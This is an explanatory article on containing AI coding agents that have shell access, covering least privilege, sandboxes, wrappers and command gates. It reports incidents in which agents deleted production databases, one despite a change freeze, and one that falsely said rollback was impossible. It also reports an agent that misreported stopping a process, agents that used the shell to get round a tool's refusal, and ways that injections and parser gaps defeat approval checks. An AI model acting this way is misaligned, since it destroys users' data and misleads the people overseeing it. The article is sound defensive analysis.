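# Shell access for AI agents: when to withhold it and how to contain it

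## What a shell is and what it lets an agent do

Shell access for AI agents means letting a language model issue commands to a computer through the text interface that programmers and system administrators use. A shell is the program behind that interface. It reads a line of text and starts the programs the line names. Common shells include Bash, zsh and PowerShell. Coding agents rely on the shell because nearly everything a programmer does outside the editor, from searching files to running tests, already has a command, so one tool can replace hundreds. An agent with a shell can also do anything else the user's account can do, such as delete a home directory or copy private files to a stranger's server. Granting shell access therefore looks much like giving a person administrator access.

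For example, a developer might ask an agent to fix a Python billing library that is failing a test. The agent must read the source code, install one missing package, run the tests and write a patch. Its workspace is the project's directory, and it runs under the developer's own account on their laptop. The job requires no private files outside that directory and no network connection except to fetch the package.

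### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function that ordinary software offers to the model, with a name, a description and a list of arguments. A harness is the software that offers the tools and runs the loop.

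*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the tool definitions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a tool call or a final answer, which is a message with no tool call. The harness runs each tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again until it returns a final answer. A single user request can involve hundreds of calls.

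The definition of a shell tool is very short. In Codex, it takes a command and, optionally, a working directory and a time limit. Docker's *Shell Tool* documentation, for its own agent, lists the same three arguments, with a default limit of 30 seconds. The command argument accepts any command line. By contrast, the weather service that is also in Bolin's sample list of tools accepts a latitude and a longitude, so about the worst a model can do with it is fetch the wrong forecast.

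A model acts on a computer only by sending text to local software, which carries out its requests. In *Quine* (Ke, 2026), an agent runtime built on ordinary Unix processes, the remote model keeps no state between calls and only returns structured requests, while a local program keeps the history, starts the processes and collects their results. Developers can therefore place a control between the request and the shell. One example is an execution broker, a trusted component that applies a policy and starts each command in confinement.

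### From a line of text to system calls

Suppose the agent has read the billing code and now runs the tests. The model emits a call to the shell tool with this command:

`pytest tests/test_inv*.py 2>&1 | tail -n 40`

The harness passes the string to a newly started shell, which rewrites it before running anything. The shell replaces the pattern containing the asterisk with the names of matching files, here `tests/test_invoice.py`. The `2>&1` sends error messages to the same place as normal output. The vertical bar makes the shell start two programs and feed the output of `pytest`, which runs Python tests, into `tail`, which keeps the last 40 lines. What runs depends on the files and settings at that moment as well as on what the model wrote.

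To run `pytest`, the shell searches a list of directories called PATH. According to the Linux manual's *environ(7)* page, it tries them in order until it finds an executable file with that name, so changing PATH can change which `pytest` runs.

The shell then starts each program as a process, a running program with its own memory and identification number. On Linux, the shell traditionally copies itself with `fork`, and the copy then replaces itself with the new program using `execve`. Both are system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory, processes and devices. A process can do arithmetic on its own, but it needs a system call to open a file, start another process or make a network connection.

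`pytest` makes system calls to open and read the invoice test, then executes the code in it. The test may make further system calls, for example to start a small database as another process or to open a connection and look up an exchange rate online. One line from the model can therefore start a tree of processes. Strangers wrote much of the code those processes run, because the test imports libraries, including the package the agent installed a minute ago.

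When the processes finish, the harness collects the 40 lines of output and an exit status, a small number in which zero conventionally means success, and adds them to the prompt. (By default a shell reports the status of the last program in such a chain. Here that is `tail`, which succeeds even when the test fails, so the model has to read the text.)

Each process in the tree starts with what its parent had. It runs under the same account, so it can open the same files. It receives a copy of the parent's environment, a list of name-and-value pairs that programs use for settings and developers often use for passwords and access tokens. According to the Linux manual's *fork(2)* page, it also receives copies of the parent's open file descriptors, the handles through which a process uses files it has already opened. An ordinary Linux account can by default connect to any address the machine can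 reach, so network access doesn't need to be inherited. If the developer's session holds a token for the company's package server and the harness passes its environment on, `pytest` can read that token, and so can every library the invoice test imports.

Docker's documentation describes an optional feature that lets `sudo`, the command for running something as an administrator, prompt the user for a password through a private channel. The harness puts the channel's address and a session token in environment variables, which every child process of the command can see, not only `sudo`. The variables don't contain the password itself, which limits the exposure.

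The same documentation describes each call as running in a "fresh, isolated shell session", which means that a variable set in one call is gone by the next. This isolation does not confine the command, which can still change files permanently. Docker warns that the tool gives agents "full access to the system shell" and recommends a separate sandbox mode for additional isolation.

### Accounts, root and ambient authority

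The Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* page describes two categories of processes in traditional Unix systems, on whose design Linux builds. A process whose effective user ID is zero runs as root, the superuser, and bypasses all of the kernel's permission checks. The kernel checks the permissions of any other process based on its user and group. An agent running as root can therefore replace the operating system's own files, including its security settings.

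Running the agent under the developer's account protects the operating system from the agent, but does much less to protect the developer's source code, login keys, browser sessions and documents, which all belong to that account. On a personal laptop, these are most of what anyone would want to protect.

The permission check also does not depend on the purpose of the request. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". On Unix, for example, a program opens a file by naming it, without presenting a credential for that particular request, and the request succeeds or fails depending on which account the program runs under. The paper defends an alternative called the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. With capabilities,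 a program can reach only what it has created or what another program has handed to it.

Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that holds authority from several sources and that someone manipulates into misusing it. In the classic example, a compiler has permission to write to a billing file. A user names that file as the place for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrites the bills without exceeding its permissions. An agent with a shell is always in the compiler's position, because it uses the developer's authority while processing text that can come from anywhere.

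User accounts are also a coarse unit for assigning permissions. Miller and colleagues knew of no system based on access lists that assigned permissions to individual processes; in practice, such systems grouped processes by user account. The invoice test therefore has the same permissions as the developer's mail program. A sandbox can separate the two because it restricts what one program and everything it starts can reach.

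### Three sources of harm

An agent can misuse this authority because it makes a mistake, an outsider hijacks it, or it pursues a goal nobody gave it.

An agent can cause harm by mistake, without anyone intending it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that mistakes a shared resource for one that exists only for testing. In the billing job, the agent might clear out a database that looks like a stale test database but is one a colleague is using. Anthropic lists overeager behaviour separately from mistakes, but the two can be grouped together for containment because in neither case is anyone trying to get past a control.

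Hijacking works through prompt injection, which is text in a file, web page or tool result that the agent mistakenly follows as an instruction. Suppose the newly installed package has a README file. One line says the tests need a certain setting, and the agent should act on it. Another line tells AI agents to post their environment variables to a web address. Both reach the model as text in the same prompt. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that following newly found instructions is part of what makes agents useful, since an agent learns to use a tool by reading its documentation. The paper distinguishes an attack from a legitimate change of plan by where the instruction came from and how far it alters the task. Agents have trouble keeping track of where instructions came from. Pirch and colleagues examined four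 popular general-purpose agents and found that all of them mixed trusted and untrusted data in one context.

The remaining case is a misaligned model, which pursues an unwanted goal of its own. For instance, it might turn off the logging of its commands without being asked. Anthropic wrote in early 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for it. Anthropic was describing only its own models at that time, and models have become considerably more capable since, so its observation is a poor reason to leave misalignment out of a design.

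Anthropic says the defence is to block the action, whatever the cause. That is right, but how strong the block has to be depends on the cause. A confirmation prompt before a deletion catches many slips, but an attacker can keep rewording injected text until something works, and a capable model with its own aims can study the controls from the inside and behave well while someone is watching.

### Least privilege and the reference monitor

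Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language models, when many people began to share one machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) is a report to the US Air Force on how to let people with different security clearances use the same computer. Earlier defences had mostly kept outsiders out, but Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run arbitrary programs. A hijacked agent with a shell is in very nearly the same position. The panel found that designers of commercial systems had assumed a benign environment and built controls to contain accidents and errors.

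It proposed the reference monitor, a checkpoint that compares every attempt by a program to use another program, some data or a device with a list of what the user may do. Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements the idea. It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise its decisions can't be trusted. The system must invoke it on every access, because any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise there is no basis for believing that it meets the other two requirements.

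Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system running on a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but it suspended that check while most of the operating system was running, including when the operating system handled input and output for a user. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Teams hired to break in had also repeatedly succeeded.

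Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Two of them closely match Anderson's requirements. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small so that people can inspect it for unwanted ways in, which normal use does not reveal. A third principle, least privilege, is that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

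For the billing job, least privilege means that the agent can read the source code and the installed libraries, write in the workspace, fetch one package from one server, and run the tests. It has no access to the developer's keys, mail or other projects. These permissions were easy to list because the job is small and familiar. Christodorescu and colleagues explain why this is harder in general. A phone app has a fixed purpose and fixed code, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs and others can check them. An agent receives its task in a sentence, and the next sentence can change the task. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on an issue in a project tracker, which requires permission to write in one comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires no write permission. The system has to revise the permissions between the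 two requests, when untrusted text from the page is already in the agent's context.

A language model cannot serve as its own reference monitor, the component that checks every request against a security policy, because nobody can prove that the model will always apply the policy correctly. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a monitor refuses improper requests 99 percent of the time, an attacker can look for the other 1 percent. Pirch and colleagues make the same point about safety instructions in an agent's configuration files, which guide the model's output but enforce nothing, and which later text can override.

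Enforcement has to happen outside the model, and the kernel is the obvious place for it because the billing job needed a system call for every file, process and connection. But a sandbox enforced there covers only the processes placed inside it. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from outside servers have to supply their own guardrails. The Linux kernel is also too large to meet Anderson's third requirement. It has tens of millions of lines of code and misses the requirement by a far wider margin than GCOS III did. Saltzer and Schroeder allowed for such cases by offering their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. They asked designers who break one to show that they have accounted for the trouble or that it does not matter.

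## Whether an agent should have a general shell

A developer setting up the billing repair can give the agent a shell, a few fixed tools, or both. Least privilege favours the fixed tools, because nobody can list in advance everything a shell permits. But most of the danger comes from the account, credentials and network access available through the shell, and the developer can restrict those without removing the shell.

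### The argument for withholding it

A reviewer can learn almost nothing about what an agent will do with a shell tool from the tool's short definition, because the command it accepts can itself be a program. Shells have variables, loops and conditions, and one line can download another program and start it. The agent can do anything its account can do, in any order and any number of times. Software can't do the review either, because Rice's theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, rules out any general method for deciding from a program's text how it will behave when it runs. A checker that always gives an answer will therefore block some harmless programs or let some harmful ones through.

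Agents also use permissions that a task doesn't call for. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) gave an agent running on GPT-5.1 five tools, for reading files, writing files, running shell commands, making web requests and starting a build pipeline. One task needed only the two file tools, but the agent also used the shell in four of ten runs. The misuse was mild, since no attacker was involved and no secret leaked. Newer models may choose their tools better, but a developer can't assume that an agent will leave a shell unused when the task doesn't need it.

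A reviewer who can't list every command an agent might run can at least list the files, credentials and machines its account can reach. For a fresh container holding one project, that list is short. On a developer's laptop, it includes years of old configuration files, and hardly anyone knows what is in all of them. So the argument for withholding a shell is strong on the laptop and much weaker in the container.

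### Agents that destroyed data with valid permissions

In July 2025, the company Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building with it. Fortune (2025) reported that the database covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and, according to SaaStr, had repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. The agent then wrongly reported that nobody could roll back the deletion, but Lemkin recovered the data. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the app was only a demonstration, though its data was real, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work to the episode.

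When asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback. Its permissions explain more. Heise online reports that Replit was using one database for preview, testing and production, which SaaStr's team had never imagined. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and announced an automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can read production data through a copy but can't change it.

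The next case is disputed. In December 2025 part of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, went down while engineers were using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions, and the engineers did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would for such a change.

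Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the event affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region. It also says the cause was a misconfigured role, which could have led to the same result with any developer tool or a manual change. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

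The two accounts are easier to reconcile than Amazon suggests. A role with too many permissions turns an agent's bad choice into an outage, but it does not explain why the agent chose deletion. The Decoder remarks that adding peer review only after the outage "sits uneasily" with calling it simple user error.

In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. According to the founder, Jeremy Crane, quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, removed the database and its volume-level backups with a single request. The outage lasted 30 hours. Railway, which hosted the database, published Abdelwahab's account of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to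 fix something unrelated when it found a Railway access token in a file on the user's machine. It then sent a deletion request with `curl`, a command-line program for web requests. The token was valid for the customer's whole account, although Railway also offers tokens for a single project. Railway's programming interface carried out deletions at once, while its web dashboard held them for 48 hours. Railway recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to both.

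Such losses continue. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relayed a Swedish newspaper's report that an agent with access to a production server had deleted a competition show's finished season. The backup system had also failed, so the editors had to restart from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor".

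In all four cases, a system carried out a request that its rules allowed. We can learn more from the remedies than from the arguments about blame. None of them depends on a better model. Replit took away the agent's permission to change production data, Amazon added a second person, and Railway made deletion reversible.

We can't tell from these cases whether agents make such mistakes more often than people do. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that they do, and news reports cover the disasters but not the jobs that went well. This kind of loss also doesn't require a shell, since a fixed tool with permission to delete a production volume could have done the same damage at PocketOS. But the shell let the agent build its own request with a token it found, bypassing the safer routes Railway had designed.

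A broader sample is consistent with the headlines. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) studied OpenClaw, a self-hosted personal assistant that can run commands on its users' machines. From more than 25,000 Reddit posts and 358 issues that the project had tagged as security-related, the researchers kept 162 posts and 180 issues that described a concrete concern. They mapped these to 521 instances of known software weaknesses, mostly failures of access control, exposure of sensitive data, injection and unsafe execution. They treat these as reports and did not confirm that anyone could exploit them. The 543 pieces of advice that users gave each other, nearly all of which would have been familiar to a system administrator in the 1990s, fell into seven groups: least privilege, isolation, monitoring, checks on third-party code, careful handling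 of credentials, human approval and network restrictions.

### How far the comparison with an administrator holds

An organisation that makes someone an administrator also permits actions it can't list. It relies on the person's judgement and on controls around the account. The same is true of a shell on a developer's laptop.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Ring-0 by Default*, describing today's agents as running "in effect" in ring 0, the processor mode in which the kernel runs without restrictions. The kernel still checks the developer's permissions when an agent runs under the developer's account, so the description is an overstatement if taken literally. Their claim is that an operating system runs untrusted programs at a lower privilege level than its own, but there is no lower level within the agent for commands that come from untrusted text.

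Li and colleagues tested how closely coding agents resemble operating systems by looking for agent equivalents of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Eleven carry over with essentially the same meaning. Another 65 have no equivalent, and most of those are protections, such as quotas and tamper-proof logs. The researchers judged 84 of the 116 mechanisms by reading documentation and reasoning about design. They tested 25 in experiments and changed two verdicts as a result, both from "missing" to "present but unreliable". The exact count will change as products do, but a few wrong verdicts would not alter the general picture.

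The comparison with an administrator does not apply when the shell has little to act on. Suppose the billing agent gets a shell in a disposable virtual machine with a copy of the source code but no credentials or network connection. Even as root, the agent can do little more than ruin the copy and waste some electricity before the developer deletes the machine. The main remaining risk is the patch, which somebody will later run outside the machine with more authority. An agent without a shell can be far more dangerous if it has a tool that sends requests to a cloud provider using a token for the company's whole account.

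Another of Goel's scenarios separates the two factors. The agent's environment variables contained secrets, and the agent exposed them in all ten runs. After Goel removed the secrets from the environment, the agent exposed none in ten further runs and still completed every task. Ten runs of a synthetic task is a very small experiment, but the result needs little statistical support because a program can't leak a secret it never had.

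In another respect the comparison is too generous to agents. An employer knows who its administrators are and can hold them responsible. A human administrator who finds instructions to an AI system in a README file does not obey them. People are also slow, which gives colleagues time to object, whereas the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Abdelwahab says that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and sometimes makes things worse. Railway had an interest in blaming the agent, so that generalisation should be treated with some caution. Even so, an organisation can't rely on hiring checks, training and fear of dismissal to restrain an agent, and has to rely more on technical controls.

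### What privileged administration would require

The practices organisations have long used to manage people with dangerous access also suit an agent that needs such access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* adapts many of them. Cyber-security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) jointly wrote this guidance and issued it in May 2026.

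Each agent should have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates and its own role, so that an organisation can limit the agent without limiting its user and can tell their actions apart in a log. Coding agents don't normally have one. Li and colleagues found that they act as the user. Some agents also start sub-agents for part of a job, and in all 45 runs a sub-agent could write outside the workspace exactly when its parent could. For the billing job, a separate identity could simply be a new user account that owns a copy of the project and nothing else.

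Careful administrators do their everyday work from an ordinary account and raise their privileges only for a particular operation. For agents, the guidance recommends issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when they are needed, and granting narrow rights for each part of a task. It also warns against checking permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval. For example, a billing agent might have permission to download from the package server for the two minutes that an installation takes, then lose it before running any tests.

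Some actions should also wait for a person's approval. The guidance lists system resets, network egress and the deletion of critical records as candidates. It says that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Reviewers tire when they get too many requests, so approval works best for a few actions that are hard to undo.

A record of an agent's actions is unreliable if the agent can edit it. Li and colleagues ran three command-line coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, in containers without internet access. With permission checks turned off, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite the transcript of their own session. The researchers also inserted a correctly formatted forged entry, which all three products loaded as a user message when the session resumed. An altered log can therefore mislead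 an investigator and direct the agent's next actions. The Five Eyes agencies recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it.

Access must also end when someone withdraws it. The guidance calls for revoking elevated rights as soon as the work is done, but a process may still be running at that point. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task when the process was still running. Codex CLI stopped its task properly, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one. An organisation therefore can't rely on the agent's report that it has finished. To revoke a shell, it has to end the whole tree of processes that the shell started and cancel any token they might have copied.

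This is a lot of setup for a failing test. An empty environment and a separate account would give the billing job most of the benefit. The full set of practices is worth the effort when an agent must work with something that nobody can recreate.

### Narrow tools and wrappers

The main alternative to a shell is a set of narrow tools. Each does one kind of thing and takes arguments of fixed types, such as a whole number from 1 to 300 or one name from a list. The software rejects any other value before anything runs. A wrapper is a narrow tool built around an existing command. It always starts the same program with options the developer has chosen, and puts the model's arguments in fixed positions. A good wrapper starts the program directly instead of passing a string through a shell, so an asterisk or vertical bar in an argument has no special effect.

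The billing job seems to need four such tools: one to read a file in the project, one to install a named version of a package, one to run a test file and one to write a patch. A reviewer can read all four definitions in a few minutes, and none of them includes sending mail or deleting a database.

Developers can also remove dangerous options from a tool. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes how Prisma, which makes database software for programmers, removed the reset command in version 8 of its product, so an agent can't wipe a database by running that command at the wrong moment. This is better than a warning, which a model may ignore, as Lemkin's agent did. However, an agent with a shell and the database password can still delete the data through another program.

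A general shell lets an agent bypass the restrictions on its other tools unless the same restrictions apply to the process that runs the shell. Gemini CLI's file tool refuses to write outside the workspace, even with approval prompts turned off. Li and colleagues asked for a file outside the workspace and let GPT-6.1 Sol choose how to proceed. In all five runs the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Nobody had attacked the agent. The researchers found the same gap in network access, where the web-fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI check the destination but a shell command does not.

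A narrow purpose doesn't guarantee narrow permissions either. The Five Eyes guidance gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and can write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both.

Railway recommends its own predefined tools over raw access to its programming interface. These tools limit an agent to the actions they support, which may be many, and they restrain it only if it has no other means of access. Abdelwahab's claim that with them "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is therefore too strong. Their more certain advantage is that they leave no token on the disk for an agent to find.

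### A tool that runs the tests

A test-running tool shows both what a wrapper achieves and where it stops. Its definition could be:

`run_tests(file: a name from the list of test files, time_limit: 1 to 300 seconds)`

The model passes `tests/test_invoice.py` and a limit of 60 seconds to the wrapper. The wrapper checks the name against the list and the number against the range. It starts `pytest` by its full path, so a changed PATH can't substitute another program. It then returns the end of the output and the exit status of `pytest`, whereas the earlier piped shell command returned the exit status of `tail`. The model can't add options, redirect the output or chain a second command.

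The `run_tests` tool can still run any program that the account can run. `pytest` executes the test and the libraries it imports, automatically loads files named `conftest.py`, and loads any plugins specified in the project's settings. An agent that can write to any of these files can therefore choose what code runs. For example, it can add Python code to the test to start another program, then call `run_tests`. This takes two calls instead of the one a shell would need. It works even if the wrapper has no bugs, because running tests means running the code they reach.

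Making the test files read-only is worth doing because it keeps the agent from weakening the test to make it pass, but it doesn't stop the agent from choosing some of the code that runs. The agent's job is to change the billing library, and the test has to execute that library to check the change. File permissions can't prevent this without also blocking the repair.

Goel's experiment included a tool of the same kind, which started a build pipeline. The agent only asked for the pipeline to run, but the pipeline's scripts sent secrets out in all ten runs. Checking the scripts against a policy before running them reduced this to zero in ten runs. That is encouraging, but the scenario was fixed and synthetic, and an attacker who rewrites a script until it passes would be a much harder test.

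So `run_tests` needs the same confinement as a shell, but it still has advantages over a shell when both are confined. An agent is less likely to delete the wrong directory when none of its tools takes the name of a directory to delete. The log lists test runs instead of improvised commands. An attacker who wants to run code must first get the agent to write it into a file, where the developer may notice it in the patch. The developer can also confine each tool differently, for example by letting the installer reach the package server while giving the tests no network access.

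When the work involves running code, wrappers mostly reduce accidents and make the record easier to read, while the sandbox limits the worst damage the agent can do. Wrappers also limit that damage when the work doesn't involve code that the agent can write. For example, a tool that looks up an invoice's status can be safe because of its definition and permissions alone.

### The case for the shell

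The strongest reason to offer a shell is that developers can't predict what a repair will need. The invoice test might fail because of a missing system library, a file saved in the wrong character encoding or a change a colleague made last month. With a shell, the agent can check for each of these using existing programs. An agent with only the four tools above would get stuck, and the developer would have to write a fifth tool or investigate by hand.

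A shell tool also takes up less room in the prompt than the definitions of a hundred specialised tools. Models already know the common commands, and Abdelwahab reports that most coding agents can use a command-line program without first reading a formal description of it. Shell commands can be combined, so a single command line can search a thousand files and return only the three relevant lines.

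Most product makers give their agents a shell. Of the five agents that Li and colleagues surveyed, Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and the open platform OpenHands all provide one, and AutoGPT provides one in part or as an option. This is evidence that a shell is useful, but not that it is safe.

It is harder to say how much an agent loses without a shell. In Goel's first scenario, limiting the agent to an approved list of tools ended its unneeded shell use, but task success fell from 70 to 60 percent and runs took about 36 seconds longer. The shell use was bound to end, because an agent can't use a tool that isn't on its list. The drop in success amounts to one more failure in ten runs, which could easily be chance. The task also needed only file operations, so it couldn't show what an agent loses when a shell would have been useful. A fair comparison would give the same model the same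 repair jobs, once with only a shell and once with many specialised tools.

There is also a security argument for the shell. Someone must write, review and update each wrapper, and a wrapper that runs with more authority than the agent can become a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote the billing file. With fifty wrappers, a reviewer has to check each one for mistakes, whereas a shell inside a sandbox has only one boundary to get right. This fits Saltzer and Schroeder's preference for small protection mechanisms. The argument assumes that the sandbox works and contains nothing valuable, and neither assumption holds on an ordinary laptop account.

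### What the Five Eyes guidance recommends

The guidance is more restrictive overall than its individual recommendations suggest. The agencies advise organisations never to give agents "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They recommend starting small and adding access and autonomy in stages, with restricted interfaces or sandboxing where needed. Until security practices and standards mature, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also recommend asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, or could be simplified or dropped.

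One of the guidance's better recommendations is that organisations keep a list of approved tools and versions and restrict agents to it. The recommendation has a gap, because the guidance does not discuss shells as a separate class of access. A general shell would be a single entry on the list, just as a weather tool would. But an agent with a shell can run every program that its account can run, so the rest of the list restricts very little. An organisation that follows this advice should record what each tool can reach as well as its name.

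A shell under a developer's own account is clearly broad access, so the guidance rules it out. A shell in a sandbox that holds one project fits the advice on staged deployment much better. It is less clear whether the billing job counts as low-risk and non-sensitive, because the source code may be confidential and a remote model will receive parts of it however well the commands are confined. A strict reading would exclude much of the programming that companies now give to agents. The agencies wrote for governments and operators of critical infrastructure as well as for ordinary businesses, and a software company could reasonably accept more risk with its test suite than an electricity company does with its control systems.

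### Choosing by task

A developer can decide by asking what the task must run and what it could damage. The options below are ordered from least to most authority, and the developer should choose the first one that lets the agent finish the job.

| Access | When it fits | Example | What must be in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shell | The agent only has to read and write text | Review a patch, or explain why a test fails from its output | Read access to the relevant files only |
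| Wrapper | The actions are few and known in advance, and none runs code that the agent can change | Look up an invoice, or restart one named service | Typed arguments, and permissions as narrow as the tool's purpose |
| Confined shell | The agent must run code it has written, or needs commands that nobody can predict | Repair the billing library | A sandbox with a copy of the project, no unneeded credentials, limited network access and a person to review the patch |
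| Temporary administrator session | The agent must change a live system and no wrapper covers the change | Diagnose and repair a damaged production server | A separate identity, expiring rights, approval for irreversible steps, a log outside the agent's reach, a reliable way to stop it and a backup that somebody has tested |

An organisation that can't meet the conditions in the last column should choose an option higher in the table, even if the agent then completes less of the work. For example, instead of being given an administrator session, the agent can write out the commands for a person to read and run.

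The billing repair requires a confined shell because the agent has to run code it has just changed. The package installation can go through a wrapper, the only program allowed to contact the package server. If the fault is in the live billing database, the agent's permissions should stay as they are. The agent can write the correction and test it on a copy, and the developer can then decide who applies it to the live database.

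## Checking commands before they run

The billing agent needs a shell, and the developer wants to stop harmful commands before they run. The harness already has each command as text, so the easiest control is to check the text and refuse the harmful ones. Agent products do this in five ways and often combine them.

| Control | What goes in | What decides | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
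| Denylist | The command line as text | A list of forbidden patterns | The harness returns an error, and the agent tries something else |
| Allowlist | The program's name or the start of the line | A list of permitted commands | The harness asks the user or returns an error |
| Parsed rules | The programs and arguments that a parser finds in the line | Rules that answer allow, ask or deny | "Deny" returns an error, and "ask" passes the question to the user |
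| Human approval | The command line, sometimes with the agent's explanation | The user | The agent learns of the refusal and waits or changes course |
| Model approval | The command and part of the conversation | A second language model with a written policy | The agent receives the reason, and repeated refusals bring in a person or end the run |

### Lists and parsed rules

A denylist covers only the commands its author thought of, and it can also block harmless ones. A pattern that forbids `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, does not stop a Python script from deleting them, and one that forbids the word `shutdown` also blocks a search for that word in the billing code.

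An allowlist is safer because a command its author forgot leads to a question instead of an accident. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this default in 1975. But the protection depends on narrow entries, and users write broad ones to avoid being asked. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic gives 5 percent for rules that allow every command, and another 43 percent for rules that allow an interpreter such as Python, which will run any program the agent writes. (It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule.)

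*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file always allowed the agent to start a second Codex agent that had its safeguards off. Pre-approvals that look narrow can also fail. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (Trail of Bits, October 2025) describes how the security firm bypassed human approval in three popular agents using commands that the agents had pre-approved.

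Parsed rules improve on both lists by splitting a line into the separate programs it names, so a forbidden command can't get through by following a permitted one. *ParseGap* (2026), a study of such checks in coding agents, defines a common design in which a gate parses the command and then allows it, asks the user or denies it. If the gate allows the command, it passes the original string to the shell, which parses it again. Wherever the two parses differ, the shell runs something other than what the gate approved. A gate can avoid this by starting the programs itself from its own parsed version, as a wrapper does, but it then has to recreate every shell feature the agent uses.

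Some commands are hard to judge even when they parse correctly. *CARE* (2026) describes a checker that scores commands with fixed rules and passes the doubtful ones to a language model. In one example, a command copies a folder of finished software to another machine. The rules can only return a warning, because a command that leaked data would look much the same, and the model then allows the copy.

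### What a command line leaves out

Even a perfect parser reads the command line before the shell changes it. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019), a mathematical model of the standard Unix shell, describes the order of these changes. The shell first fills in home directories, variables, arithmetic and the output of any embedded commands. It then splits the result into words and replaces patterns with the names of matching files, so one word on the line can become several. Finally, it removes the quotation marks.

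If a colleague adds `test_inventory.py` to the billing project tomorrow, the agent's earlier command, `pytest tests/test_inv*.py`, will run that file as well as the invoice test. A gate can't determine which files the command will run unless it also checks the directory, and the directory can change again before the shell starts.

Checking the command line after expansion loses different information. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (2026) describes a gate that identifies the program, its arguments and the files they refer to. When a pattern matches exactly one file, the expanded command is the same as if the agent had typed the file's full name. The gate can identify the target but cannot detect that the directory's contents determined it.

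A bigger problem than expansion is that a program on an allowlist can start other programs that don't appear in the command being checked. For example, `make test` runs the project's own build instructions, which may run dozens of commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 incident reports, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine even though the script can contain anything.

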